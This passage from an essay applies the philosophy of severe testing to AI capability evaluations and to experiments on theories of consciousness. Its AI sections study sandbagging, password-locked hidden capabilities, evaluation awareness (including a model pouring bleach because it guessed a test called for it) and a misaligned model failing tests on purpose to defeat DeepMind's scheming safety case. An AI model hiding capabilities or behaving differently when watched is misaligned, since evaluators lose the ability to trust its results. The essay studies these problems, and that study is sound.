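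Dyer and colleagues also propose a statistical test that uses only the sequence of scores to distinguish sandbagging from incompetence, but they tried it only on simulated agents. They cite earlier work by Tice and colleagues, who found that adding a little random noise to a language model's parameters can improve its score if the model has been sandbagging. That method requires access to the parameters, which outside evaluators often lack.

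### Evaluation awareness

A model that recognises a test may behave better without hiding any ability. This is a problem for tests of propensity, which measure what a model tends to do.

In *SayDo*, Alt (2026) gave six models innocent-sounding instructions in scenes with a hidden hazard, such as emptying leftovers into a beaker where bleach would meet acid. In some episodes the model gave a single answer or plan, and in others it controlled a robot step by step. One model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, compared with 39% of the other episodes.

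Suspicion may have made the model more careful, but the difference could also arise because suspicion was more common in the safer type of episode. Across the models with visible reasoning, suspicion appeared in 19% of single-turn episodes and 6% of step-by-step ones. Single-turn episodes were also safer in general (21% unsafe, against 43%). Suppose a model acts unsafely in 20% of single-turn episodes and 70% of step-by-step ones, whether or not it suspects anything. With SayDo's overall rates of suspicion and its two-to-one ratio of single-turn to step-by-step episodes, 27% of the suspicious episodes and 38% of the others would be unsafe, which is close to the observed difference even though suspicion has no effect in this example.

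Obvious hazards could also make a model both suspect a test and act cautiously. But suspicion can make a model less cautious. In one episode, DeepSeek's model reasoned that the evaluation probably called for it to pour the bleach, and poured it.

Experiments that change a model's suspicion that it is being tested are better evidence. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) describes work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which suppressing a model's reasoning about its situation increased covert misbehaviour, and inserting thoughts about being tested reduced it. The paper also cites Anthropic's finding that internal signs of recognising a test appeared in about 26% of problems from a coding benchmark, but in under 1% of real conversations. Models stated this suspicion less often than the internal signs appeared, so studies that rely on visible reasoning, such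 as SayDo, probably undercount it.

Vishwarupe and colleagues prove that a difference between a model's behaviour in test-like situations and in ordinary use cannot be detected from an average score. Suppose one model shows a behaviour in every test-like situation and never in ordinary use, and another shows it half the time in both. If half the runs come from each kind of situation, both models average 50%, however many runs there are.

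If a model misbehaves in a test, the claim that it can misbehave is safe, even if it misbehaves at a different rate in ordinary use. But the difference matters for claims about how often it misbehaves. Suppose a test finds misbehaviour in 5% of runs, and the rate in ordinary use is 25%. The test would seem to support the claim that the rate in ordinary use is below 10%, which would be false.

### Models with a known hidden capability

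Evaluators can estimate d by running the evaluation on models that they know have the capability. These models serve as positive controls.

In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues trained language models to hide a capability unless the prompt contained a password. They then tried to recover it without the password. Some models had an ordinary password lock, and others had a new one designed to resist elicitation. The hidden capabilities were solving programming tasks and answering multiple-choice questions related to weapons of mass destruction.

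| Method | Multiple-choice questions | Programming tasks, resistant lock |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Recovered the capability | Failed |
| Steering the model's internal activity | Failed | Failed |
| Fine-tuning (further training) | Recovered the capability | Recovered the capability |

Combining methods helped, and Hofstätter and colleagues recommend fine-tuning wherever possible. An evaluator who used only prompts on the programming tasks would have reported that a capable model was incapable. For capabilities hidden in this way, d is close to zero for prompting, and so is the severity of a null result.

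Estimating d well takes many controls. If evaluators recover the capability in all of 20 prepared models, the claim that d is above 0.86 has a severity of 0.95. To support the claim that d is above 0.95 equally well, they would need to recover the capability in all of 59 models.

Even then, the estimate applies only to models like the prepared ones. A password lock suppresses a whole skill, so training on some questions is likely to restore the rest. A model that sandbagged on its own might be more selective. Redwood Research imagines a developer that has ten dangerous tasks, trains the model on five and tests it on the others. If the model underperforms on only one of the test tasks, the training may not correct that underperformance. Hofstätter and colleagues' own results also give reason for caution, because prompting worked on one kind of task and failed on another.

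Natural positive controls would avoid some of this artificiality. Hofstätter and colleagues note that people have brought out hidden abilities in some models long after release. Evaluators could check whether their current methods would have found those abilities, though this sample leaves out any abilities that nobody has discovered yet.

### Searching until something works

Elicitation often means trying one prompt after another until something works. This need not be the data dredging that Mayo criticises, though it can look like it, and her thalidomide example shows why. After women who had taken the drug gave birth to babies with deformities, researchers searched for some time for an animal in which it had the same effect, and eventually found one in New Zealand rabbits. In a passage from her 2018 book, quoted in a reader's comment on *Are Controversies in Statistics Relevant for Responsible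 AI/ML?*, Mayo says that the search did no harm because the effect was already known to be genuine, so the researchers had no need to rule out a fluke.

AI evaluators usually don't know in advance that the capability exists, so the comparison holds only where luck cannot explain a success. If a model writes a complex program that works on the five-hundredth prompt, it has shown the capability despite the 499 earlier failures. On a multiple-choice test, though, luck can explain a high score. A model that guesses at random on 100 questions with four options will average 25%, but the best of 500 prompts will score around 38%. Evaluators who pick the best prompt should therefore test it again on new questions.

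A null result is stronger evidence that a model lacks a capability when the evaluation tried many kinds of prompts, because each kind could have revealed the capability. Thalidomide illustrates the danger of a narrow search. Mice are less sensitive to the drug than rabbits and primates, so finding no birth defects in mice alone would have been poor evidence of safety. According to the Society of Toxicology's *The Tragedy of Birth Defects*, developers must now test drugs for birth defects in at least two species.

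Brandon Reines, the reader who quoted the passage, objects that researchers who can choose any species and strain can reproduce virtually any result in animals. Fine-tuning raises a similar doubt, because it may teach a capability instead of revealing one. Evaluators can check for this by giving the same training to a model known to lack the capability.

### Google DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

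An inability argument holds that a system is safe because it lacks the capability to cause the harm. Google DeepMind published one in 2025 about scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that a model's developers did not intend. It took the form of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The claim was that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm when used inside the company, even if it were misaligned, meaning that its goals differed from its developers' intentions. The argument has two steps:

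- To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and at least a basic awareness of its own situation.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro does not have both, because it performed poorly on five evaluations of stealth and eleven of situational awareness.

Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months on the case. They published their findings in April 2026 in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues).

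The reviewers dispute the first step by citing disasters that required no stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers, and in 2012 bad code cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million within 45 minutes. Both were accidents, and Knight Capital's loss is below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm. The examples undermine the case's headline claim, which covers every kind of severe harm, more than its argument, which is about scheming.

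The objections to the second step are stronger. Nine of the eleven awareness tests check whether the model notices that it must change a configuration file to finish a task, so the reviewers count only about three distinct tests. A model might also fail these tests because it is bad at using tools. The reviewers find that two of the five stealth evaluations provide meaningful support for the claim and two are weak evidence against it. They conclude that the results moderately support the claim that the model cannot reliably do these particular tasks, but only weakly support the claim that it lacks the capabilities that matter in real use.

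They also argue that the case assumes what it is trying to prove. A misaligned model with even modest strategic awareness would have the means and a motive to fail tests of that awareness. The test is therefore not severe, because it could easily have given the same reassuring result if the claim were false.

Independent evidence against sandbagging could break this circle. Redwood Research suggests checking whether the model can think of sandbagging strategies, whether its scores follow the trend set by earlier models, and whether it fails mostly on the harder problems. A model that had only just acquired the necessary awareness would probably sandbag clumsily enough to be detected on some tasks. This argument is reasonable for a model near the threshold but much weaker for its more capable successors. The reviewers say that the safety case included no such argument and no technique for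 countering sandbagging.

Google DeepMind had already listed sandbagging, evaluation awareness and poor elicitation among the weaknesses of its case, and it expected the conclusion to hold only in the near future. It had a chance to comment on a draft of the review, but the published version includes no reply. The reviewers could not tell whether the case had informed a decision to use the model or was only a research exercise. They judged it by the stricter standard but still called it more explicit than most public safety arguments.

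No amount of testing from the outside would have met their standard. They note that engineers of systems that could cause severe harm typically have to show failure probabilities of around one in a billion. By the rule of three, showing this would take about three billion trials without a failure, even if the test caught every failure.

### Errors that nobody has listed

Calculating severity requires the probability of a result if the claim is false. *Notes on Mayo's Notion of Severity* points out that this probability is sometimes impossible to obtain. If someone who is only guessing makes 100 yes-or-no judgements, the chance of at least 60 correct answers is about 3%, so 60 correct answers are good evidence of some real ability. But if the claim is that the person is guessing, calculating its severity requires the probability of the result if they are not guessing. That depends on their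 success rate, which could be anything other than 50%, and knowing only that they are not guessing doesn't determine how probable each rate is.

Within a statistical model, calculating at the boundary of the claim is often enough, as with the success rates in failed attempts. But "this model lacks situational awareness" has no such boundary. It could be false because the model sandbagged, because its awareness depends on information it accumulates over many sessions, or for a reason nobody has thought of.

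Dale (2022), in *The Combinatorics of Falsification and Hypothesis Testing*, tries to avoid the difficulty by counting possibilities instead of assigning probabilities. On this account, a hypothesis passes a severe test if it fits the data and rules out nearly all the patterns that could have appeared. This does not help with rare capabilities. The hypothesis that a model always fails rules out all but one of the 1,024 possible patterns of success and failure in ten attempts, so ten failures would count as a severe test. Yet a model with a 1% success rate would have a 0.90 probability of failing all ten times.

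Mayo answers the objection in *An Error-Statistical Philosophy of Evidence* (2004) by testing for one error at a time, so each inference needs only the denial of the particular claim being made. *StatSci and PhilSci* (Mayo 2012) gives the example of Harry, who seems to have extrasensory perception (ESP). A significance test may show that his results are not due to chance, but it does not show that ESP explains them, because that claim could be wrong in other ways that the test did not examine.

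Severe testing works well for narrow claims about AI models. Evaluators can show that fine-tuning would probably have uncovered a password-locked skill, or that a change of setup makes little difference to a score. The Bayesian alternative also has limits. Barrett and colleagues wanted to estimate how much more probable the evidence was if each claim was true than if it was false, but they answered in words because they considered the numbers too subjective.

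Ruling out specific errors works less well for the claim a regulator needs, that the model cannot cause the harm by *any* route. It supports that claim only if the list of errors includes every important one. Redwood Research states this premise explicitly, saying that an argument from elicitation must begin by showing that the developer has adequately listed the ways a model might underperform. The errors may also be connected. Unlike a faulty thermometer, a model that recognises tests could adjust to the checks and defeat several at once.

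Evaluators can at least test their list of possible errors. Another team could hide capabilities in some models without telling the evaluators which models or how. The share of hidden capabilities that the evaluators find would measure how well they handle errors they did not anticipate, although the test would not cover errors that neither team could imagine.

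## Have theories of consciousness passed severe tests?

The problem of unlisted errors is worse in the science of consciousness because so many theories can explain the same result. *Methodological issues in consciousness research* (Kirkeby-Hinrup, Stephens and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of work from 2007 to 2017 that found at least 29 theories, each with its own conception of consciousness.

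The most ambitious experiments so far concern two theories of consciousness. One of them, integrated information theory (IIT), holds that consciousness is a system's power to affect itself as a whole, beyond what its separate parts can do. A quantity called Φ measures this power. IIT's proponents think Φ is highest in the back of the human brain, where neurons form grid-like networks.

Global neuronal workspace theory holds that people become conscious of information when the brain broadcasts it widely, making it available for speech, memory and planning. Its proponents expect a sudden burst of activity, called ignition, when this happens, and they think the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, plays a central part in it.

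### Methods that predict the verdict

In *The ConTraSt database for analysing and comparing empirical studies of consciousness theories*, Yaron and colleagues (2022) examined 412 experiments that researchers had interpreted in light of at least one of four leading theories. Only 15% of the experiments challenged a theory, and only 7% compared the predictions of two or more. The team then trained a program to guess, from an experiment's methods alone, which theories the experiment supported. The program was right 80% of the time, compared with the 68% expected from guesses based only on how often each theory was supported.

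If an experiment's method largely determines which theory its results support, the experiment had little chance of producing evidence against that theory, even if the theory is false. Its support for the theory therefore has low severity.

Part of the pattern can be explained without bias. The best predictor of which theory an experiment supported was whether it compared states of consciousness, such as waking and sleep, or particular contents, such as pictures that people did or didn't see. About 79% of the experiments supporting IIT studied states, while 73% of those supporting workspace theory studied contents. When Yaron and colleagues analysed the two kinds separately, methods predicted the supported theory at best only slightly better than chance. So the database mainly shows that the theories have rarely faced the same test.

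### The Cogitate experiment

Proponents of IIT and workspace theory therefore agreed to an adversarial collaboration, an experiment that rivals design together, with predictions fixed in advance. Neutral researchers in the Cogitate Consortium collected and analysed the data. The results appeared in *Nature* as *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025).

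The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and invented letters, each for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds, and watched for a few targets. The researchers scanned 120 of them with fMRI, which tracks blood flow in the brain, and 102 with MEG, which picks up the brain's magnetic fields. The other 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their skulls. Every picture was easy to see, so nobody could blame a failed prediction on a faint stimulus.

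| Question | IIT is in trouble if | Workspace theory is in trouble if | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does brain activity reveal what a person sees? | The back of the brain does not reveal both category and orientation, or prefrontal data add information (not a critical test for IIT) | The prefrontal cortex does not reveal both category and orientation | Both regions revealed category, but only the back clearly revealed orientation. Prefrontal data added nothing. |
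| How does the brain maintain an experience? | Activity and information at the back do not last as long as the picture | The prefrontal cortex does not respond both when a picture appears and when it disappears | Some activity at the back lasted. The prefrontal cortex responded only when the picture appeared. |
| Which areas synchronise? | Areas that respond to faces or objects do not stay in synchrony with early visual areas | Those areas do not synchronise briefly with the prefrontal cortex | The preregistered measure found neither pattern. |

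The researchers could tell faces from objects with more than 95% accuracy using intracranial electrodes at the back of the brain, and about 70% using those at the front. Guessing would give 50%. They could tell which of three orientations a face had with 35% accuracy using prefrontal MEG signals, when guessing would give 33%, and even that small signal may have leaked from the back of the brain.

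The criteria were lenient on the question about maintaining an experience, because a theory could pass on any one feature of the picture. IIT passed even though information about a face's orientation faded after half a second. Passes under this rule are therefore weaker evidence for a theory, and failures are stronger evidence against it.

The team tuned its fMRI and MEG analyses on one third of the usable data and ran them on the other two thirds (73 participants for fMRI and 65 for MEG) to guard against biasing selection effects. It held back no intracranial data, because such recordings are rare. The most damaging result for workspace theory comes from those recordings, so it lacks this safeguard.

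### A missing response

Workspace theory predicted that the prefrontal cortex would respond when a picture appeared and again when it disappeared, as the brain updated the workspace's contents. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed this pattern. A looser exploratory search found one electrode that responded both times, but it responded earlier than predicted.

Most null results in brain research are easy to dismiss because the equipment may have missed the signal. This one had two natural positive controls. The same analysis found the predicted pattern at ten electrodes in visual areas, so it was able to detect the pattern. And 123 prefrontal electrodes responded when a picture appeared, so the equipment was able to record responses there.

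At the back of the brain, 25 of 657 electrodes (3.8%) showed lasting activity, which was enough for IIT to pass. If the workspace pattern were equally common in the prefrontal cortex, about 25 electrodes there should have shown it. None did, and although electrodes in the same patient are not independent, chance is a poor explanation for that result.

IIT's failure on synchrony is much weaker evidence. Only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex, so the test could easily have missed a real effect. The preregistered measure supported neither theory. The team then tried another measure, which is less sensitive to noise, and found brief connections with the prefrontal cortex, as workspace theory predicts. That is some support, but the theory had two chances to pass.

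Defenders of workspace theory had an explanation for the missing response. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues had already written in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions* (2023) that ignition should follow a picture's disappearance only if the person consciously notices it. Participants were watching for targets and had no need to notice when a picture vanished. Ferrante and colleagues doubt that this saves the prediction, because the blank screen clearly changed what participants experienced.

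The condition was in the protocol before the results came out, so nobody invented it as an excuse. But it weakens the test unless researchers measure what participants notice.

A later change looks more like a repair. The 2023 protocol said that the workspace could store an unchanging experience without continuous activity. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026), which plans similar experiments on animals, instead says workspace theory predicts that activity continues for as long as the experience does. It also says that the theory does not directly predict a response to the picture's disappearance. The human data do not obviously support the new version, since prefrontal activity distinguished faces from objects only briefly.

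Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi, two leading proponents of IIT, helped write the animal protocol. It counts the first two Cogitate results in IIT's favour and acknowledges that the experiment found no lasting synchrony.

Negro (2024), in *(Dis)confirming theories of consciousness and their predictions*, reports two replies by Stanislas Dehaene, a leading proponent of workspace theory. Dehaene wanted to wait for the second Cogitate experiment before judging the theories, and he pointed out that the first had not tested Φ or any of IIT's other mathematics. Negro notes that one could also say the first experiment had not tested the central idea of workspace theory.

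The second experiment compares pictures people notice with equally strong ones they miss because their attention is elsewhere. As of December 2026, the consortium does not appear to have published its verdict on the preregistered predictions. A conference abstract, *Two stages of processing for visual awareness*, reports brain-wave results from a video-game experiment of this kind. In a third of the trials, the game paused and players said whether they had just seen a picture. The researchers trained a program to tell "seen" from "unseen" trials and used it to label the rest.

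Two early brain waves accompanied seen pictures whether or not players had to report them. A later wave, the P3b, which some researchers had considered a sign of conscious access, appeared only when players had to report. The P3b's absence when no report was required is more informative than the early waves' presence. If the program labels trials "seen" because their brain activity resembles that of other seen trials, the early waves will probably appear in those trials even if the player saw nothing.

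### The eclipse of 1919

Negro, a philosopher at Tel Aviv University, argues that even the successful predictions did not severely test either theory. On Mayo's account, a severe test of IIT is one that IIT would probably fail if it were false. But recurrent processing theory, which attributes consciousness to feedback loops within sensory areas, also predicts that the back of the brain is enough for consciousness. Several other theories share the workspace prediction that the prefrontal cortex is necessary. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige, 2026) likewise concludes that such an experiment counts against a class of predictions rather than one theory.

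IIT's success is also weak evidence because every theory holds that visual areas process pictures. Researchers would therefore expect to find information about a visible picture there even if consciousness depended on something else. Ferrante and colleagues accept that their method may track the processing of pictures, but they were trying to refute predictions rather than find where consciousness occurs.

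Negro contrasts this with the solar eclipse of 1919, when British expeditions measured how much the sun bends starlight. Einstein's theory predicted a deflection of 1.75 arcseconds at the sun's edge, and Newton's predicted 0.87. The expeditions measured 1.98 (standard error 0.18) in Brazil and 1.61 (standard error 0.45) off West Africa. The claim that the deflection exceeds Newton's value has a severity of about 0.95 on the African measurement and above 0.999 on the Brazilian one. Negro concludes that Einstein's theory of gravity passed a severe test.

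Mayo herself draws a narrower conclusion. In *Excursion 3 Statistical Tests and Scientific Inference* (2018), a part of her book, she says the eclipse gave evidence for only a small piece of Einstein's theory, a deflection of roughly the size he predicted. She separates three questions:

- Is there a deflection of the predicted size?
- Does the sun's gravity cause it in the way Einstein described?
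- Is Einstein's theory right about gravity as a whole?

The measurements bear directly on the first question, but answering the second took further work. The astronomers photographed another field of stars with the same equipment and found no comparable shift, so the instruments were not responsible. Some physicists suggested that the sun's outer atmosphere had bent the light, but an atmosphere dense enough to do that would have made passing comets explode.

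The third question remained unanswered. The philosopher John Earman objected that in 1919 nobody could rule out unknown theories of gravity that predicted the same bending of light, so Einstein's theory would not pass by Mayo's standard. Mayo agrees and thinks this is the right result.

The eclipse and the Cogitate experiment are therefore more alike than Negro suggests, since both can severely test a local claim without severely testing a large theory. Mayo also says that finding no deflection would have been poor evidence against Einstein, because the astronomers' instruments could easily have missed so small an effect. The failure to find the synchrony that IIT predicts resembles that case. The missing prefrontal response is better evidence because the experiment had positive controls for it.

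### From local results to a theory

Mayo's three questions suggest a similar division for theories of consciousness:

| Level | Workspace theory | IIT | How severely Cogitate tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | The prefrontal cortex responds when a picture disappears | The back of the brain stays synchronised | Fairly severely for the workspace theory, weakly for IIT |
| Brain location | The prefrontal cortex shares all conscious content | The back of the brain is enough | Partly, since the missing orientation counts against the workspace claim but IIT's success was easy |
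| Core | Consciousness is global broadcasting | Consciousness is integrated information | Not at all |

Negro worries that if only severe tests count, the Cogitate experiment contributed little. He finds this unacceptable because the experiment did challenge both theories. But he overlooks the local claims, which he elsewhere grants can be severely tested. His stronger complaint is that Mayo's account does not specify how many local failures should lead scientists to give up a theory.

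Negro turns to the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who described science as a competition between research programmes. Each programme has a core, which its supporters protect, and auxiliary assumptions, which they revise when predictions fail. A programme is progressive if its revisions lead to new predictions, some of which come true. Otherwise it is degenerating, and scientists eventually leave it for a better rival.

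On this view, Dehaene could reasonably keep the workspace theory after one failure. The prediction about the prefrontal cortex depends on assumptions about which neurons do the broadcasting and where they are, and one of those could be wrong. IIT's prediction that the back of the brain is enough for consciousness likewise depends on a particular formula for Φ and on facts about anatomy. Negro proposes that a prediction should count for less the further it is from the theory's core.

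He also gives more weight to bold predictions that no rival shares. IIT makes one such prediction, that inactive neurons can contribute to consciousness if they are still able to fire, but not if researchers have disabled them. If an experiment confirmed this, the result could not easily be counted as support for recurrent processing theory. Some critics doubt that anyone can test this prediction.

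Lakatos's account describes scientists' behavior more accurately than a simple race in which each experiment eliminates a theory. But although the new workspace prediction of continuous activity would be progress if animal experiments confirmed it, defenders could always revise the theory again if it failed. Severity helps because it applies to the revised prediction too, which passes a severe test only if the new experiment could have shown it to be false.

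Mayo's answer is to build up slowly. *Preregistration Does Not Improve the Transparent Evaluation of Severity* (Rubin, 2025) quotes her 1996 statement that severe tests of higher-level theories become possible "when enough is learned from piecemeal studies". Einstein's theory, for example, had few links to experiment for about forty years after the eclipse, and Mayo describes it as poorly tested during that time, not improbable. Radio measurements of quasars later gave precise values for the deflection, and testing revived between 1960 and 1980. Mayo says physicists still accept only the parts of the theory that have passed severe tests.

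Prasanta Bandyopadhyay and colleagues object that a theory made of many local claims is less probable than any one of them, so each added success seems to make the whole theory harder to believe. Their argument applies to probability, not severity. Suppose a theory consists of five claims and passes only if all five pass. If the theory is false, at least one claim is false, and a severe test of that claim would probably detect the error. The whole theory is therefore tested at least as severely as its least severely tested claim.

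This works only if the five claims make up the whole theory. The core of IIT is the claim that consciousness is integrated information, which goes beyond any list of claims about where and when the brain is active. Even if every claim on such a list passed, the core would still be untested.

### Testing animals until the evidence is strong

Gibbons and colleagues plan to record from individual neurons in macaques and mice. They will also disrupt the prefrontal cortex, with electrical stimulation in macaques and with light in mice, to see how this affects information elsewhere in the brain. This should be a better test of the prefrontal cortex's role than recording alone, because activity there could accompany an experience without contributing to it.

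The researchers will collect data until a Bayes factor reaches 10 in favour of an effect. Mayo would object to this optional stopping unless they also report how often the procedure would reach 10 with no effect present. For an exact null hypothesis and a proper prior fixed in advance, that happens at most one time in ten. For a single comparison, the claim that there is some effect would then have a severity of at least about 0.90, which is respectable but below the usual 0.95. The protocol contains around fifteen comparisons, and a positive result on just one of them is enough for IIT to pass the timing test.

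Mayo's complaint about missing alternatives is more serious. A Bayes factor of 10 might favour "the prefrontal cortex carries information about the picture" over "it carries none", but neither hypothesis is a theory of consciousness. Gibbons and colleagues say that other theories share the predictions and that their results will not definitively prove any theory.

Some outcomes of the experiment would not distinguish the two theories. When the researchers disrupt the prefrontal cortex, workspace theory passes if information further back in the brain changes in macaques and declines in mice. IIT passes if decoding of that information stays above chance. If decoding accuracy fell from 90% to 70% in both species, both theories could pass.

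### What reports can show

All these experiments assume that researchers know what their subjects experience. With people, researchers usually rely on what participants say or do. Kleiner and Hoel (2021), in *Falsification and consciousness*, argue that this puts theories in a dilemma. A theory predicts a system's experience from measurements of its inner workings, while the experimenter infers the experience from reports. The theory fails if the inferred experience is not among those it predicted.

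The first possibility is that the reports and the inner workings can vary independently. Then, in any case where the theory's prediction agrees with the report, an experimenter could replace the brain with a machine that gives the same answers but works differently inside. The experimenter would infer the same experience as before, but the theory would predict a different one, so it would be false. This argument is easy to apply to IIT because engineers can convert a network with feedback loops into one without them that produces the same outputs. Under IIT, the first network has a Φ above zero and the second has a Φ of zero.

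If the theory's predictions depend entirely on reports, the prediction and the inference can never disagree, so no experiment can refute the theory. In Mayo's terms, it passes every test with zero severity.

A defender of IIT can reply that the first half of the dilemma assumes the machine's reports are as trustworthy as a person's. A mismatch shows only that either the theory or the inference from the reports is wrong. People can justify trusting one another's reports by appealing to their similar brains and their own experience, but neither reason applies to a machine built to give the same answers. This reply protects IIT from automatic refutation, but if nobody can trust the machine's reports, those reports can't confirm IIT's claims about the machine either.

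Chatbots raise this difficulty in practice because a system trained on human text can reproduce the behaviour that people treat as a sign of feeling. The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch call this the gaming problem. A chatbot trained on millions of human descriptions of pain and joy would claim to have feelings whether or not it had any, so the claim is almost no evidence that it does. If its developers trained it to deny having feelings, the denial is no better as evidence that it has none.
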